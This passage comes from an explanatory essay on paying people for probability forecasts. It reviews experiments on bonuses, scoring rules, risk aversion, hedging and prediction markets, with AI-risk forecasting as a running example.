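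In a second type of task, students chose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. In one version the rule was about numbers and colours, and in the other it was that nobody under 18 may drink alcohol. A third type was the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 shillings, although 10 comes to mind first.

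The table gives the approximate percentage of correct answers. The last column shows how much longer students spent on each question when the bonus was $130 instead of $1.30.

| Task | No bonus | $1.30 | $130 | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 34 | 38 | 48 | 35% |
| Rare disease or event, in percentages | 11 | 11 | 8 | 47% |
| Rare disease or event, in counts | 25 | 25 | 33 | 52% |
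| Card rule, numbers and colours | 12 | 19 | 14 | 30% |
| Card rule, drinking age | 53 | 59 | 62 | 28% |

Averaged over all the tasks, students spent about 40% more time with $130 at stake than with $1.30, so they clearly took the larger bonus seriously. But they did significantly better only on the Cognitive Reflection Test. They did slightly worse on the percentage version of the disease problem and the abstract card problem, and the sample was large enough to rule out a gain of more than about 4 points. The results for the easier versions are less precise and don't rule out a gain of well over 10 points.

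Enke and colleagues also tested whether an irrelevant number would influence people's estimates. They gave each student a number near 20 or near 80, based on the last digit of the student's phone number. Students said whether some quantity, such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was higher or lower than their number, and then estimated the quantity. Those given a number near 80 gave estimates about 30 points higher than those given a number near 20. A chance to earn more than a month's income did not change this gap, even though students offered it spent 24% longer on the question.

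More time seems to have helped mainly when students were already able to notice a mistake. Anyone who checks the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball question will find that 10 and 110 make 120, which is more than the stated total, but rereading the mammogram problem doesn't show how to solve it. Among students offered the same bonus, those who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to answer it correctly.

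Before seeing the results, 68 researchers and economics students predicted, on average, that performance would improve by about 25% when the bonus rose from nothing to $1.30, and by another 25% when it rose to $130. They were right that the mistakes would not disappear, but they greatly overestimated how much the bonuses would help.

### Business owners forecasting their own sales

Money might do more for people answering a question about their own work than for the Nairobi students, who were solving unfamiliar puzzles. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) asked the heads of 6,594 American businesses, nearly all of them founders or chief executives, to predict their revenue through a payments company over the next three months. Because the company processed the payments, the researchers could check every forecast against the actual revenue. They collected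 18,060 forecasts over five years. Only 18% were within 10% of the actual figure, and on average the forecasts were about 16% too high.

In three of the ten rounds, Bloom and colleagues varied the reward for a forecast within 10% of the truth, from nothing to $400. Owners who could earn nothing spent about 50 seconds on the question. Those who could earn $300 or more spent about 110 seconds, and their optimism almost vanished. But each additional $100 raised the share of forecasts within 10% of the truth by only 0.9 percentage points, so a $400 reward would raise it from about 16% to just under 20%.

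It may seem odd that people could lose most of their optimism and still be nearly as inaccurate. The explanation is in how errors add up:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors.

With Bloom and colleagues' measure, the average error was 0.163 and the average squared error was 0.812. The square of 0.163 is about 0.027, so the overall tendency to be too optimistic made up only about 3% of the average squared error. The rest came from wide variation in individual owners' errors, with some forecasts too high and others too low. Larger rewards lowered forecasts across the board, including those of owners who were already too pessimistic, and the average squared error did not measurably change.

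Having owners look up their recent revenue improved their forecasts more than paying them for accuracy did, and it was much cheaper. In a separate experiment, the researchers told half of the owners to check this figure on their account page with the payments company before forecasting, which took about 45 seconds. This cut the average squared error by about 14% and raised the share of forecasts within 10% of the truth by 2 percentage points, roughly the effect expected from adding $220 to the reward. Owners could already view the page for free at any time. Those who received no special help would have won the reward slightly more often if they had repeated the previous quarter's revenue instead of making their own forecasts.

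One reason they didn't look may be that they saw no need. When Bloom and colleagues asked owners how likely they were to win the reward, the average answer was 63%, more than three times the actual rate. Someone that sure of a forecast expects to gain little by checking it.

Neither the rewards nor the account page improved the business owners' forecasts in the next round. But the German respondents still gave better answers about school spending around twelve days later, when no bonus was offered. They had learned a fact they could remember, whereas the business owners had a new quarter to predict each time and went back to their old habits.

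### What extra effort can achieve

In a 1999 review of experiments with financial incentives, Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth compared answering a question to producing goods, with effort as the labour and the person's knowledge and skill as the capital. Money can quickly increase effort, but more effort achieves little if the person lacks the knowledge and skill to use it. They concluded, in a line Enke and colleagues quote, that "no replicated study has made rationality violations disappear purely by raising incentives". That still holds after the Nairobi experiment, which raised the incentives much further than most earlier studies had.

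Most of the other results fit too. People answering the inflation survey for a flat fee put in very little effort, and ordinary knowledge was enough to rule out a 20% rise in prices. Few Germans knew what schools cost, but anyone could find out in seconds with a search engine. Average earnings could not be found that quickly, and payment didn't help there. The students who failed the mammogram problem needed a method that nobody had taught them or that they didn't think to use.

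The business owners fit this pattern less well, because they had both the data and years of experience. Many of them seem not to have realized that their forecasts needed checking. The students in Nairobi were also confident, rating their certainty at about 6 out of 7 on the card problems, even though they got most of the abstract versions wrong. Money gives people a reason to work harder, but people who don't know where they are going wrong will probably spend the extra time on the wrong thing.

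This account could be used to explain any result, because one can always say that people had the necessary skill if payment improved their answers and lacked it if it didn't. The account is only useful if someone can judge in advance which questions people will answer better if they try harder, and the researchers who tried to predict the Nairobi results didn't do this very well. Some cases are easier to judge, though. Payment should help most when people are answering carelessly and could easily give a better answer.

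A specialist's estimate of the risk from AI is very different from that. Someone like Hubinger has presumably already put far more effort into the subject than any bonus would prompt, and there is no published figure to look up. If the specialist's reasoning contains a mistake, it has survived years of thought and argument. That makes it more like the mistakes people in Nairobi still made when offered a month's income than like a careless guess about inflation, so payment may not correct it. Research on economic forecasting offers some support for this. Drobot and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Michael Keane and David Runkle, which found that professional forecasts did not suffer from a lack of payment, although professionals also have a reputation to protect.

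But a researcher who has spent a decade studying how AI systems could go wrong may have spent only a few minutes deciding whether to say 5% or 10%. Payment might prompt that person to do some simple checks. For example, a 10% chance of extinction within ten years means a risk of about 1% a year if it is spread evenly, and someone who finds 1% a year far too high or too low has a reason to revise one of the two figures. Such checks make a person's estimates more consistent with each other, though not necessarily correct.

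The experiment with business owners suggests that asking people to check something specific may work better than offering them money and hoping they think to check it. Before giving a new probability, an AI researcher could look up their past predictions about AI and see how they turned out, much as the owners looked up last quarter's revenue. Bloom and colleagues also had some owners practise on made-up businesses and others think through several scenarios before forecasting, but neither exercise made a measurable difference.

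## Can the payment rule itself distort the answer?

Someone paid by the quadratic rule earns the most on average by reporting what they believe, but many people also care about the worst outcome. Suppose the top payment is $100 and a person thinks an event has an 80% chance. Reporting 80% pays $96 if the event happens and $36 if it doesn't, an average of $84. Reporting 70% pays $91 if it happens and $51 if it doesn't, an average of $83. Reporting 70% therefore lowers the average payment by $1 but raises the worse payment by $15. A person who dislikes risk may well prefer that, just as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays back on average.

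The more a person dislikes risk, the further their report moves from their belief. If the value they get from money grows with its square root, so that $100 is worth only twice as much to them as $25, their best report is about 74% when they believe 80%, and about 26% when they believe 20%. Risk aversion always pulls the report towards 50%, where the payment is $75 whatever happens.

Researchers can try to undo the distortion by measuring each person's attitude to risk with a separate set of gambles and using the result to correct their reported beliefs. However, any error in that measurement carries over into the corrected beliefs.

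### Paying in chances of a prize

Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui proposed the binarized scoring rule in 2013 as a way round this, building on an idea that Healy traces to C. Smith in 1961 and Savage in 1971. The person reports a probability, and once the outcome is known, a computer uses the quadratic scoring formula to calculate a score between 0 and 1. That score is the person's chance of winning a fixed prize, say $8, rather than nothing, in a random draw by the computer.

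With only two possible payments, dislike of risk should make no difference, because people prefer a higher chance of $8 to a lower one however cautious they are. The overall chance of getting the $8 depends on the report in the same way as average pay does under the quadratic rule, so the honest report is again the best.

Experimenters can run the rule without mentioning squares. The computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 100. The person wins if the event happens and their report is above the smaller number, or if the event does not happen and their report is below the larger one. If they report 80 and the event happens, they have a 96% chance of winning, because both numbers are above 80 4% of the time.

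The argument assumes that people combine the two kinds of chance correctly. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely, and reports that, has a 96% chance of the prize if it happens and a 36% chance if it doesn't. To find their overall chance, they have to multiply the first figure by 80% and the second by 20%, then add the results. According to Healy, experiments on whether people reason this way are mostly discouraging, but early tests of the scoring rule itself looked better. Hossain and Okui found that it outperformed the quadratic rule, and Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues judged the laboratory evidence consistent with the theory of paying in lottery chances.

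### Repeating a number on the screen

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the binarized rule on students in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a computer chose either a red or a blue urn. The students saw the chance that it would choose red, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%, and used a slider to report how likely the red urn was. They only had to repeat the number they had just read. They could all win $8 prizes, and were all told in the instructions that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning.

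The table shows the percent chance of winning for some possible reports. The last column combines these into the overall chance for a student who knows that red is 80% likely.

| Report | If the urn is red | If the urn is blue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| 90 | 99 | 19 | 83 |
| 80 | 96 | 36 | 84 |
| 70 | 91 | 51 | 83 |
| 60 | 84 | 64 | 80 |
| 50 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Economists would call these incentives flat, because a false report costs so little. A participant who believed 80% but said 70% would lower their overall chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents. Each guess had only a 1 in 15 chance of counting for payment, so the expected cost was about half a cent.

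Danz and colleagues varied what students knew about the formula, with about 60 students in each group. One group saw the chances of winning change on the screen as they moved the slider. Another also had a calculator that worked out the overall chance for any belief and report. A third knew only that there was a prize and that honesty gave the best chance of winning it. A fourth read a description of the two random numbers but saw no figures. The fifth started with no details, then learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. The table gives the percentage of false reports, meaning those that differed from the number on the screen. The last two columns cover only rounds in which the true chance was not 50%.

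| What students knew | All rounds | True chance 50% | Other true chances | False towards 50% | False towards nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances on screen | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 | 28.3 | 17.2 |
| Chances and calculator | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 | 16.9 | 16.4 |
| Honesty is best, no details | 21.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| Description only | 24.5 | 19.6 | 27.8 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Feedback, rounds 1–2 | 21.7 | 23.6 | 20.0 | 3.1 | 15.4 |
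| Feedback, rounds 9–10 | 34.2 | 25.5 | 40.6 | 8.7 | 27.5 |

When the true chance was not 50%, students who saw the chances of winning gave false reports more than twice as often as those who saw no details, and most of the additional false reports were too close to 50%. The average false report was about 17 points off, so these were not just slips of the slider. Students also stated beliefs after seeing balls drawn from the urn, which took some working out. When the evidence clearly favoured one urn, those who saw the chances of winning were more likely to answer exactly 50% (11.6% of the time, against 2.9% for those who saw no details).

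Risk aversion does not seem to be the cause, because students who were more cautious in a separate set of gambles were no more likely to misreport. Danz and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the false reports came from failing to combine the chances, since the calculator removed about that many. Another 38% would have happened even if students had seen no figures, which leaves 37% for other features of the incentives. Several students wrote afterwards that they had stayed at 50% because it gave them a 75% chance whichever urn the computer had chosen. They evidently preferred an equal chance either way, even when another report offered 84% overall.

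The group that got feedback fits this account less well. They made more false reports as they learned about the payments, but most of the increase was towards the nearer extreme. The feedback showed only the chance of winning for the urn the computer had chosen, which was usually the likelier one, and for that urn a more extreme report always looks better. People seem to respond to whichever part of the formula they can see.

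In a separate test, Danz and colleagues removed the question about beliefs. They offered 162 people a menu of eleven pairs of lottery tickets, matching the pairs of chances in the payoff table, and told them the red ticket had a 20% or 30% chance of counting. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When red had a 20% chance, 51% chose a pair that was too even and 20% chose one that was too lopsided. Nobody had told them which pair was best, so some may have been confused, but not about how to report a belief.

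### A gender gap that disappeared

A pull to the centre can also change a study's conclusions. In a 2007 experiment, Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund had people add up numbers for pay, then choose between a fixed rate per correct sum and a tournament against three others. Men entered the tournament more often than women who added equally well, partly because the men were more confident of winning.

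Danz and colleagues repeated this online with 142 students in California, who stated their chances of finishing first, second, third and fourth under the binarized rule. Among those who did not see the formula, men put their chance of finishing first 15 percentage points higher than women with the same performance. This difference in confidence accounted for over 40% of the gender gap in tournament entry. Among those who saw the formula, the difference in confidence was only 4 points and explained none of the gender gap in entry. It was smaller because men's stated beliefs had been further from the centre and so had more room to move towards it.

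With about 70 students in each version, the drop from 15 points to 4 has a standard error of about 8 points, so it could be due to chance. But the result from the version without the formula agrees with the original study and with a later one that used the original, simpler question.

### Paying without explaining the formula

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and found the same pull to the centre. This makes an error in the original analysis unlikely, but it can't show whether other people would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, tried to test that with new participants at a conference but got only 8 of the planned 140.

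Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) claim more broadly, in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, that the incentives in the most popular methods "discourage rather than encourage truthful revelation". The data they published with that review come from four earlier experiments, including their own and Hossain and Okui's.

The main challenge comes from Healy and Kagel's *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*. They asked students how likely they were to draw a red marble from a jar in which 12 of the 20 marbles were red. Under the binarized rule, 97% correctly answered 60%, compared with 92% of those who did not see the formula. On a coin flip, the order reversed, at 85% and 94%. Healy and Kagel also had students answer in pairs over chat, to look for deliberate misreporting, and found little. When asked how likely it was that some students knew the capital of Australia, one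 pair raised their answer from 90% to 100% after noticing that 100% seemed to give a better chance of winning.

Healy and Kagel also tried a version of the linear rule, under which anyone who believed 60% should have reported 100%. About 90% of individuals and every pair still said 60%, apparently reporting what they believed rather than what would pay best.

Healy and Kagel ask colleagues not to call their results a failed replication, because the experiments differed in several ways. They suspect that the Pittsburgh results were affected by the slider, which made it harder to give an exact answer than typing would have, and by the payment figures, which changed as the slider moved. The slider alone can't explain those results, since students who saw no formula used it too, but the changing figures could have distracted people. The questions also differed. A true answer of 60% leaves little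 room for a pull towards 50%, and Danz and colleagues found a stronger pull at 20% and 80% than at 30% and 70%.

Healy advises experimenters who use a price list to explain it in the opening instructions or an optional pop-up window, but not necessarily on the screen where people decide. Danz and colleagues got better data by hiding the figures, but were uneasy about using incentives that work best when nobody can see them. The students who saw no details could not have been responding to the formula, so they would have given the same answers if the experimenters had secretly used the linear rule. Only one of the 60 asked for the formula afterwards. They must have been honest because they were assured that honesty paid best, or because they were in the habit of telling the truth. The experiment also can't show that the prize helped, because every group could win one.

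An assurance without figures may be good enough for a question about urns, which nobody has a motive to answer falsely. But a person who wants to protect a career or promote a cause needs to know that a false answer will be expensive, and the assurance doesn't tell them that. They also have to trust it. People would be unlikely to stake money in a private bet or a market on terms they couldn't see.

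Hiding the formula may also lead to more errors on harder questions. When pairs had to update a probability after seeing one marble, 73% of those without the formula got it wrong, compared with 60% under the binarized rule and 54% under the price list. But only about 30 pairs worked without the formula, and on another hard question they made the fewest errors.

Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision instead. An experimenter who only needs to know whether someone thinks an event has more than a 30% chance can ask just that and make a wrong answer more costly. The simplest case is an even-money bet. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that risk aversion gives people no reason to misreport when both sides of the bet offer the same two payments.

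### Very small and very large probabilities

Danz and colleagues consider someone who is 99% sure of an event but reports 89%. The misreport lowers the chance of winning only from 99.99% to 98.79% if the event happens, and raises it from 2% to 21% if it doesn't. The overall chance drops by one percentage point, as it does for any 10-point misreport, but the improvement in the unlikely case is much more noticeable.

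A better formula could not remove this temptation because, as Healy and Kagel point out, every proper rule has the same lopsided trade-off. If someone is 99% sure, moving their report slightly towards 50% must raise the reward in the unlikely case by 99 times as much as it lowers the reward in the likely case. Otherwise, the honest report would not be their best choice.

The quadratic and binarized rules are also weak for rare events, because the penalty depends on the difference between the report and the belief in percentage points, not their ratio. Someone who believes 0.1% and reports 1% has overstated the risk tenfold, but with an $8 prize the expected cost is less than a tenth of a cent. The prize would have to exceed $12,000 for that misreport to cost even $1. A logarithmic rule, which scores people by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, penalizes errors in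 small probabilities much more heavily. But its penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so, as Healy notes, it can't be converted into chances of a prize.

Risk aversion also distorts small probabilities more, relative to their size. Under the quadratic rule, the person with square-root preferences reports about 3.6% when they believe 1%, and about 0.8% when they believe 0.1%. A few people who move their reports toward 50% can distort a group's average even more. If everyone believes 1% but one person in ten reports 50%, the average is 5.9%, although the median is still 1%.

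The lowest chance that Danz and colleagues gave their students was 20%, so we don't know how strong the pull would be at 1%. The pull may not keep growing as the chance nears 0% or 100%. When the balls drawn proved which urn the computer had chosen, about 85% of reports were exactly 0% or 100%. But certainty is easier to recognize than a chance of 1%, and someone who only vaguely senses that an event is very unlikely may be more easily swayed by the payments.

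Suppose a funder used the quadratic rule to pay AI researchers for forecasts of a serious accident in the coming year. If sceptics believed the chance was 1%, worried researchers believed it was 20%, and all of them had square-root preferences, they would report about 3.6% and 26%. Both groups would report more than they believed, but the ratio between their figures would fall from 20 to about 7. The funder might mistakenly conclude that payment had exposed some exaggeration by the worried researchers. If payment had stopped them exaggerating, their figure should have gone down.

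## What if the person already has a stake in the outcome?

The AI researchers in the funder's example had nothing at stake except their payment. A real researcher might own shares in an AI company and lose a lot of money after a serious accident. That person has a reason to bet on an accident even if they think it unlikely, because they would win money just when their shares had lost value. Economists call it hedging when someone chooses a bet or a report to offset a loss elsewhere rather than to express a belief. Homeowners hedge when they buy fire insurance, so the premium they pay doesn't show how likely they think a fire is.

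### Paying 46 cents for a 30% chance

Suppose an employee of an AI company has $100,000, much of it in company shares, and a serious accident would cut that to $50,000. The employee thinks there is a 30% chance of one this year. Suppose also that the value they get from money grows with the logarithm of their wealth, so an extra dollar is worth twice as much to them when they have half as much. How much would they pay for a contract that pays $1 if the accident happens?

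At a price of *c* dollars, they gain 1 − *c* if there is an accident and lose *c* if there isn't. Money counts double after an accident, so the contract is worth buying as long as

0.3 × 2 × (1 − *c*) is greater than 0.7 × *c*.

The two sides are equal when *c* is 0.6/1.3, or about 46 cents. An observer who took that price as the employee's belief would be wrong by 16 percentage points.

More generally, let *p* be the person's belief, and let *k* be the value of an extra dollar if the event happens, divided by its value if it doesn't. The most they will pay for a small contract is

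*c* = *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*).

The price equals the belief only if *k* is 1. For someone whose wealth would double if the event happened, *k* is one half, so a 30% belief gives a price of about 18 cents.

Ramsey's advice to keep the stakes small doesn't help here, because the formula already assumes a bet too small to change the person's wealth noticeably. A bet large enough to insure the employee's savings would help, but few researchers can afford to offer one. If contracts cost 30 cents, the employee would do best to buy 50,000 of them for $15,000, leaving them with $85,000 whether or not the accident happened. A dollar would then be worth the same to them either way, so they would pay only 30 cents for one more contract.

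The payment methods described earlier have the same problem. An $8 prize is also worth twice as much to the employee after an accident, so under the binarized rule they do best by reporting 46%. The same is true under a price list with a small prize or a quadratic rule with small payments.

### Do people notice the chance to hedge?

In *Belief elicitation in experiments*, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) tested whether people hedge between a game and a paid question about it. Sixty students in London played a game in which the first player could stop, giving both players 10 points, or trust a partner. The partner could then share, giving both players 14 points, or take 17 and leave the first player with 7. Students also guessed how many of the nine others in their session would share, and earned more for a closer guess. They guessed before deciding whether to trust, so a cautious student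 could insure against a selfish partner by guessing that few would share, and then take the risk of trusting.

Half of the students earned money for both the game and the guess. The others earned money for only one of the two, chosen at random, at double the rate. Paying for only one should prevent hedging, because a good result in one task can't make up for a bad result in the other. The two groups behaved almost identically. Sixteen of the 30 who could hedge trusted their partner, compared with 17 of the 30 who couldn't. In both groups, those who trusted guessed on average that about six of the nine others would share. Nobody mentioned hedging in a questionnaire afterwards.

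Hedging would have gained these students little, and the chance to do it was hard to spot, so Blanco and colleagues made it much more obvious in a second experiment in Copenhagen. Two players each chose X or Y without communicating. If they chose the same letter, both got nothing; otherwise, the one with X earned 16 points and the one with Y earned 14. Each could also earn up to 15 points by guessing the other player's choice. A student who chose X and guessed with full confidence that the other player would also choose X was sure of 15 or 16 points, worth about $18. Choosing X and confidently guessing Y would earn either 31 points or nothing.

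When both tasks paid, 13 of 40 students (32.5%) chose a letter and guessed with full confidence that the other player would choose the same one. When only one task paid, 12 of 74 (16.2%) did so. The difference is borderline significant, but the questionnaires make it more convincing, because 15 of the 40 explained how to hedge, compared with 2 of the 74.

Some students who noticed the hedge didn't use it themselves. They expected the other player to choose X as part of a hedge, so they chose Y and guessed X, hoping to win 29 points. Their guesses may have been honest, but the payments had created the behaviour they were guessing about.

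In another version, students could choose a safe guess with a guaranteed payment. Many did, and hedging almost disappeared, even though hedging would have paid better. People seem to reduce risk in whatever way is easiest to see. An employee whose savings depend on one company would probably notice the risk without being told, so hedging may be more common outside the laboratory than the London result suggests.

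### Larger payments, bonuses and side bets

Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, varied people's outside stakes directly. In June 2009 they recruited 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, where they could afford large payments. The students considered 30 possible results of rolling two ten-sided dice, with true chances from 3% to 90%. For each result, they chose a row, corresponding to a probability, from a table of payments based on the quadratic rule.

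The students were in seven groups of 41 to 48. Students in the control group could earn up to about $9, and those in a second group could earn ten times as much, slightly more than a new graduate's average monthly salary. A third group saw the larger amounts but knew they would get a flat fee. Students in two other groups received a bonus if the event happened, whatever they had reported. Students in the last two groups each got about $4 that they could keep or bet on the event.

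The table shows typical reports for the simplest kind of event when the true chance was 90%, calculated from the curves that Armantier and Treich fitted to the answers.

| Payment | Report when the true chance is 90% |
|---|---|
| Up to $9 | 84% |
| Up to $88 | 67% |
| Flat fee of $7 | 88% |
| Up to $9, plus $4 if the event happens | 79% |
| Up to $9, plus $18 if the event happens | 74% |
| Up to $9, plus a side bet that could double the stake | 78% |
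| Up to $9, plus a side bet that could quadruple the stake | 73% |

Larger payments pulled reports further towards the centre. For an event with a 5% chance, the fitted curves imply reports of about 13% in the control group and 35% when the stakes were ten times higher. Students on the flat fee came closest to the truth on average but were less consistent. They put neighbouring events in the wrong order about 1.7 times per set of ten simple events, compared with 1.1 times in the control group.

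The bonuses lowered the probabilities students reported for likely events, as the theory predicts. A student who will receive $18 if the event happens has less use for extra money in that case, and can hedge by reporting a lower probability, which pays more if the event doesn't happen. The effect was smaller than predicted, however. With the larger bonus, risk-averse students should have understated the chance of every event, but they still overstated the chance of unlikely ones.

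In theory, a side bet can make a report completely uninformative. Under the quadratic rule, raising a report of *q* slightly adds money if the event happens and takes money away if it doesn't, in the ratio 1 − *q* to *q*. At a report of 70%, each extra 30 cents if the event happens costs 70 cents if it doesn't. A double-or-nothing bet buys the same 30 cents for only 30 cents, so the student does better to lower the report and bet more, until the report reaches 50% and both methods cost the same. Anyone who bets some but not all of their money should therefore report exactly 50%, whether they believe 55% or 65%. If a successful bet returns four times the stake, they should report 25%.

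The students didn't follow this exactly, but their reports varied less with the true chance than the control group's did, and those who bet more on an event tended to understate its probability more. By the same reasoning, a risk-averse forecaster who can freely trade contracts on an event at 40 cents should report 40% under the quadratic rule, so someone paying for the forecaster's private opinion would learn only the market price.

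### Why more bets don't solve the problem

If an observer knew that the AI company's employee valued money twice as much after an accident, they could calculate the employee's actual belief from the price. A price of 46 cents means odds of 6 to 7, and halving the first number to correct for the doubled value of money gives 3 to 7, or 30%. Without that information, the observer cannot tell the employee from someone who owns no shares and thinks an accident is 46% likely.

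To see why, we can multiply each person's belief in an outcome by the value they put on a dollar in that outcome. For the employee, this gives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for an accident and 0.7 for no accident. For the person without shares, it gives about 0.46 and 0.54. The ratio is 6 to 7 for both, and that ratio determines which small bets each will accept, so they would accept and refuse the same ones, however many an experimenter offered.

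Larger bets could distinguish these two people, because the employee would become less eager to bet as the contracts made up for the loss on the shares. But suppose the employee owned no shares and valued money twice as much after an accident, however rich they were, because they would have more urgent things to spend it on. Then the two people would make the same choice on every bet, whatever its size, even though their beliefs differed by 16 points.

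Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler analysed this problem in a 1988 paper, *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. In a 2012 chapter of the same title, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld explain that the probabilities people report can depend on more than the payments for reporting them. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proved a stronger result in 1995. As Armantier and Treich describe it, an experimenter who can't observe a person's outside stakes can't recover an unbiased belief from the rates at which that person trades money between outcomes. This is true even if the experimenter knows exactly how the person values money and can run several experiments.

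Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, concludes more broadly that the tradition of defining beliefs by choices, from Ramsey and de Finetti to Savage, relies on an unstated convention that money is worth the same in every outcome. The axioms of rational choice don't imply this, so even perfectly consistent choices may yield probabilities that differ from the person's beliefs.

### Paying for one decision at random

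Experimenters can at least avoid adding stakes themselves. Blanco and colleagues recommend paying for either the game or the stated belief, chosen at random, as they did with half of their London students. They also suggest asking about a whole group of players instead of the person's own partner, which weakens the link between the two payments.

Random payment didn't entirely prevent hedging in Copenhagen. Four students who seemed to understand the rules still chose a letter and guessed that the other player would choose the same one. This guaranteed they would be right in exactly one task, giving them a 50% chance of being paid. They preferred that to relying on their uncertain judgment of what the other player would do.

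*Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) shows that random payment can also fail when the belief is about the person's own choice. Suppose a correct answer to a multiple-choice question pays $10, and stating the chance that the answer is correct pays up to $20 under the quadratic rule. A coin toss decides which task is paid. Someone who is 40% sure of their best answer expects $9.60 if they choose it and report 40%, but $10 if they choose an answer they know is wrong and report 0%.

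A price list avoids this problem because people can expect to earn more when they are more confident of being right. But no payment method works for every question. Pęski and Stewart prove, for example, that if people earn money for each correct answer on a test, paying them to state their chance of scoring above some cutoff will sometimes give them a reason to answer badly on purpose. Asking what score they expect avoids this.

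None of these methods removes a stake people already have. The employee still owns the shares whichever task the experimenter pays for. In theory, paying in chances of a prize works only if everything the person stands to gain or lose also takes that form, and researchers can't convert someone's shares into chances of a prize.

*Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) proposes two ways to deal with outside wealth that the experimenter cannot see. One assumes there is a limit to how much value a person can get from money, and may require enormous payments. The other first infers the person's outside wealth from additional choices. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) offers a design for people who value money differently in different outcomes. A decade later, Armantier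 and Treich wrote that they still knew of no paid method that dealt with the problem directly, and suggested that researchers consider not paying for accuracy at all.

Their flat-fee group gives some support to that suggestion, but those students had no reason to lie about dice. Not paying also leaves in place any motive the person already had. Blanco and colleagues borrow Karni's example of a surgeon who must estimate the chance that an operation will succeed while worrying about their reputation.

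### Betting on oneself

People may also care about what they are betting on. In a 2014 study by Owens and colleagues, people chose between betting that they would answer a question correctly and betting that someone else would answer a different question correctly. Based on their stated beliefs, they would have bet on themselves 56% of the time if they only wanted to win money, but they did so 65% of the time.

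Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, measured how much this preference inflates reported beliefs. They asked people how likely they were to have scored in the top half on a task. With the usual price-list method, people choose between betting on themselves and betting on a random draw, so anyone who likes betting on themselves has a reason to overstate their chances. Benoît and colleagues also tried replacing the random draw with a bet on the person's own performance in another task, so that people were betting on themselves whichever option they chose.

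Benoît and colleagues estimate that people's reports under the usual method were 18% higher than their true beliefs, so someone who believed 50% would say about 59%. With the new method, the average report was 54%, a little above the 50% that would be correct for the group as a whole. They conclude that at least 68% of what researchers would normally call overconfidence was deliberate overreporting.

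In a second experiment, people disliked betting that they had done badly. This is a problem for the binarized rule, which sometimes pays people for having failed. The same dislike could also affect how people forecast the results of their own work. A researcher who has spent years trying to make AI systems safe might refuse to bet on failure even at good odds and might overpay for a bet on success, and neither choice would show exactly what the researcher believed.

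### When money would be worthless

It's hard to say how valuable money would be after a catastrophe caused by AI. People who expected to need it badly for food and shelter would pay more for a contract on the catastrophe than the probability they gave it would justify, and people who expected that nobody would accept money would pay less. If the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to spend the winnings.

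The formula shows what happens as money loses its value. The table gives the most that people with three different beliefs would pay for a contract worth $1 if the event happens.

| Value of a dollar after the event, compared with its value otherwise | Belief 10% | Belief 30% | Belief 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 10 cents | 30 cents | 90 cents |
| One tenth | 1.1 cents | 4.1 cents | 47 cents |
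| One hundredth | 0.1 cents | 0.4 cents | 8.3 cents |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely will pay no more than someone who thinks it is 10% likely. A scoring rule doesn't help, as the quadratic rule shows. It pays 1 − *q*² if humanity survives, where *q* is the reported probability of extinction. Nobody could use a payment after extinction, so everyone who sees any chance of survival does best by reporting zero.

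The person who expects extinction would even sell such contracts for a cent each. If humanity survived, they would keep the cent, and if it didn't, the dollar they owed would be worth nothing to them. The price could therefore stay close to zero even if every trader thought extinction was likely. A prepaid bet avoids this by giving the pessimist money to spend before the event.

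## Do real-money markets forecast better than unpaid forecasters?

Contracts on events like elections largely avoid the problem with contracts on extinction, because money is worth about the same to most people whoever wins. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the Republican candidate wins is trading at 60 cents. Journalists would usually report this as a 60% chance. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up, and anyone who thinks it is lower can expect to profit by selling, which pushes it down. The price settles where buying and selling balance, which isn't necessarily the average of the traders' beliefs.

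### Whose probability is the price?

In 2006 the economist Charles Manski argued, along the following lines, that a prediction market's price need not be close to the traders' average belief. The buyer and seller of each contract together put up the $1 that the winner collects, so at a price of 60 cents, the buyer puts up 60 cents and the seller 40. If traders care only about average winnings and stake everything they have, 60% of the money must come from people who think the chance is above 60%, and 40% from people who think it is below. The price doesn't show how far above or below 60% their beliefs are. With equal budgets, if all the buyers believe 61% and all the sellers believe 0%, the average belief is about 37%. If the buyers believe 100% and the sellers 59%, it is about 84%.

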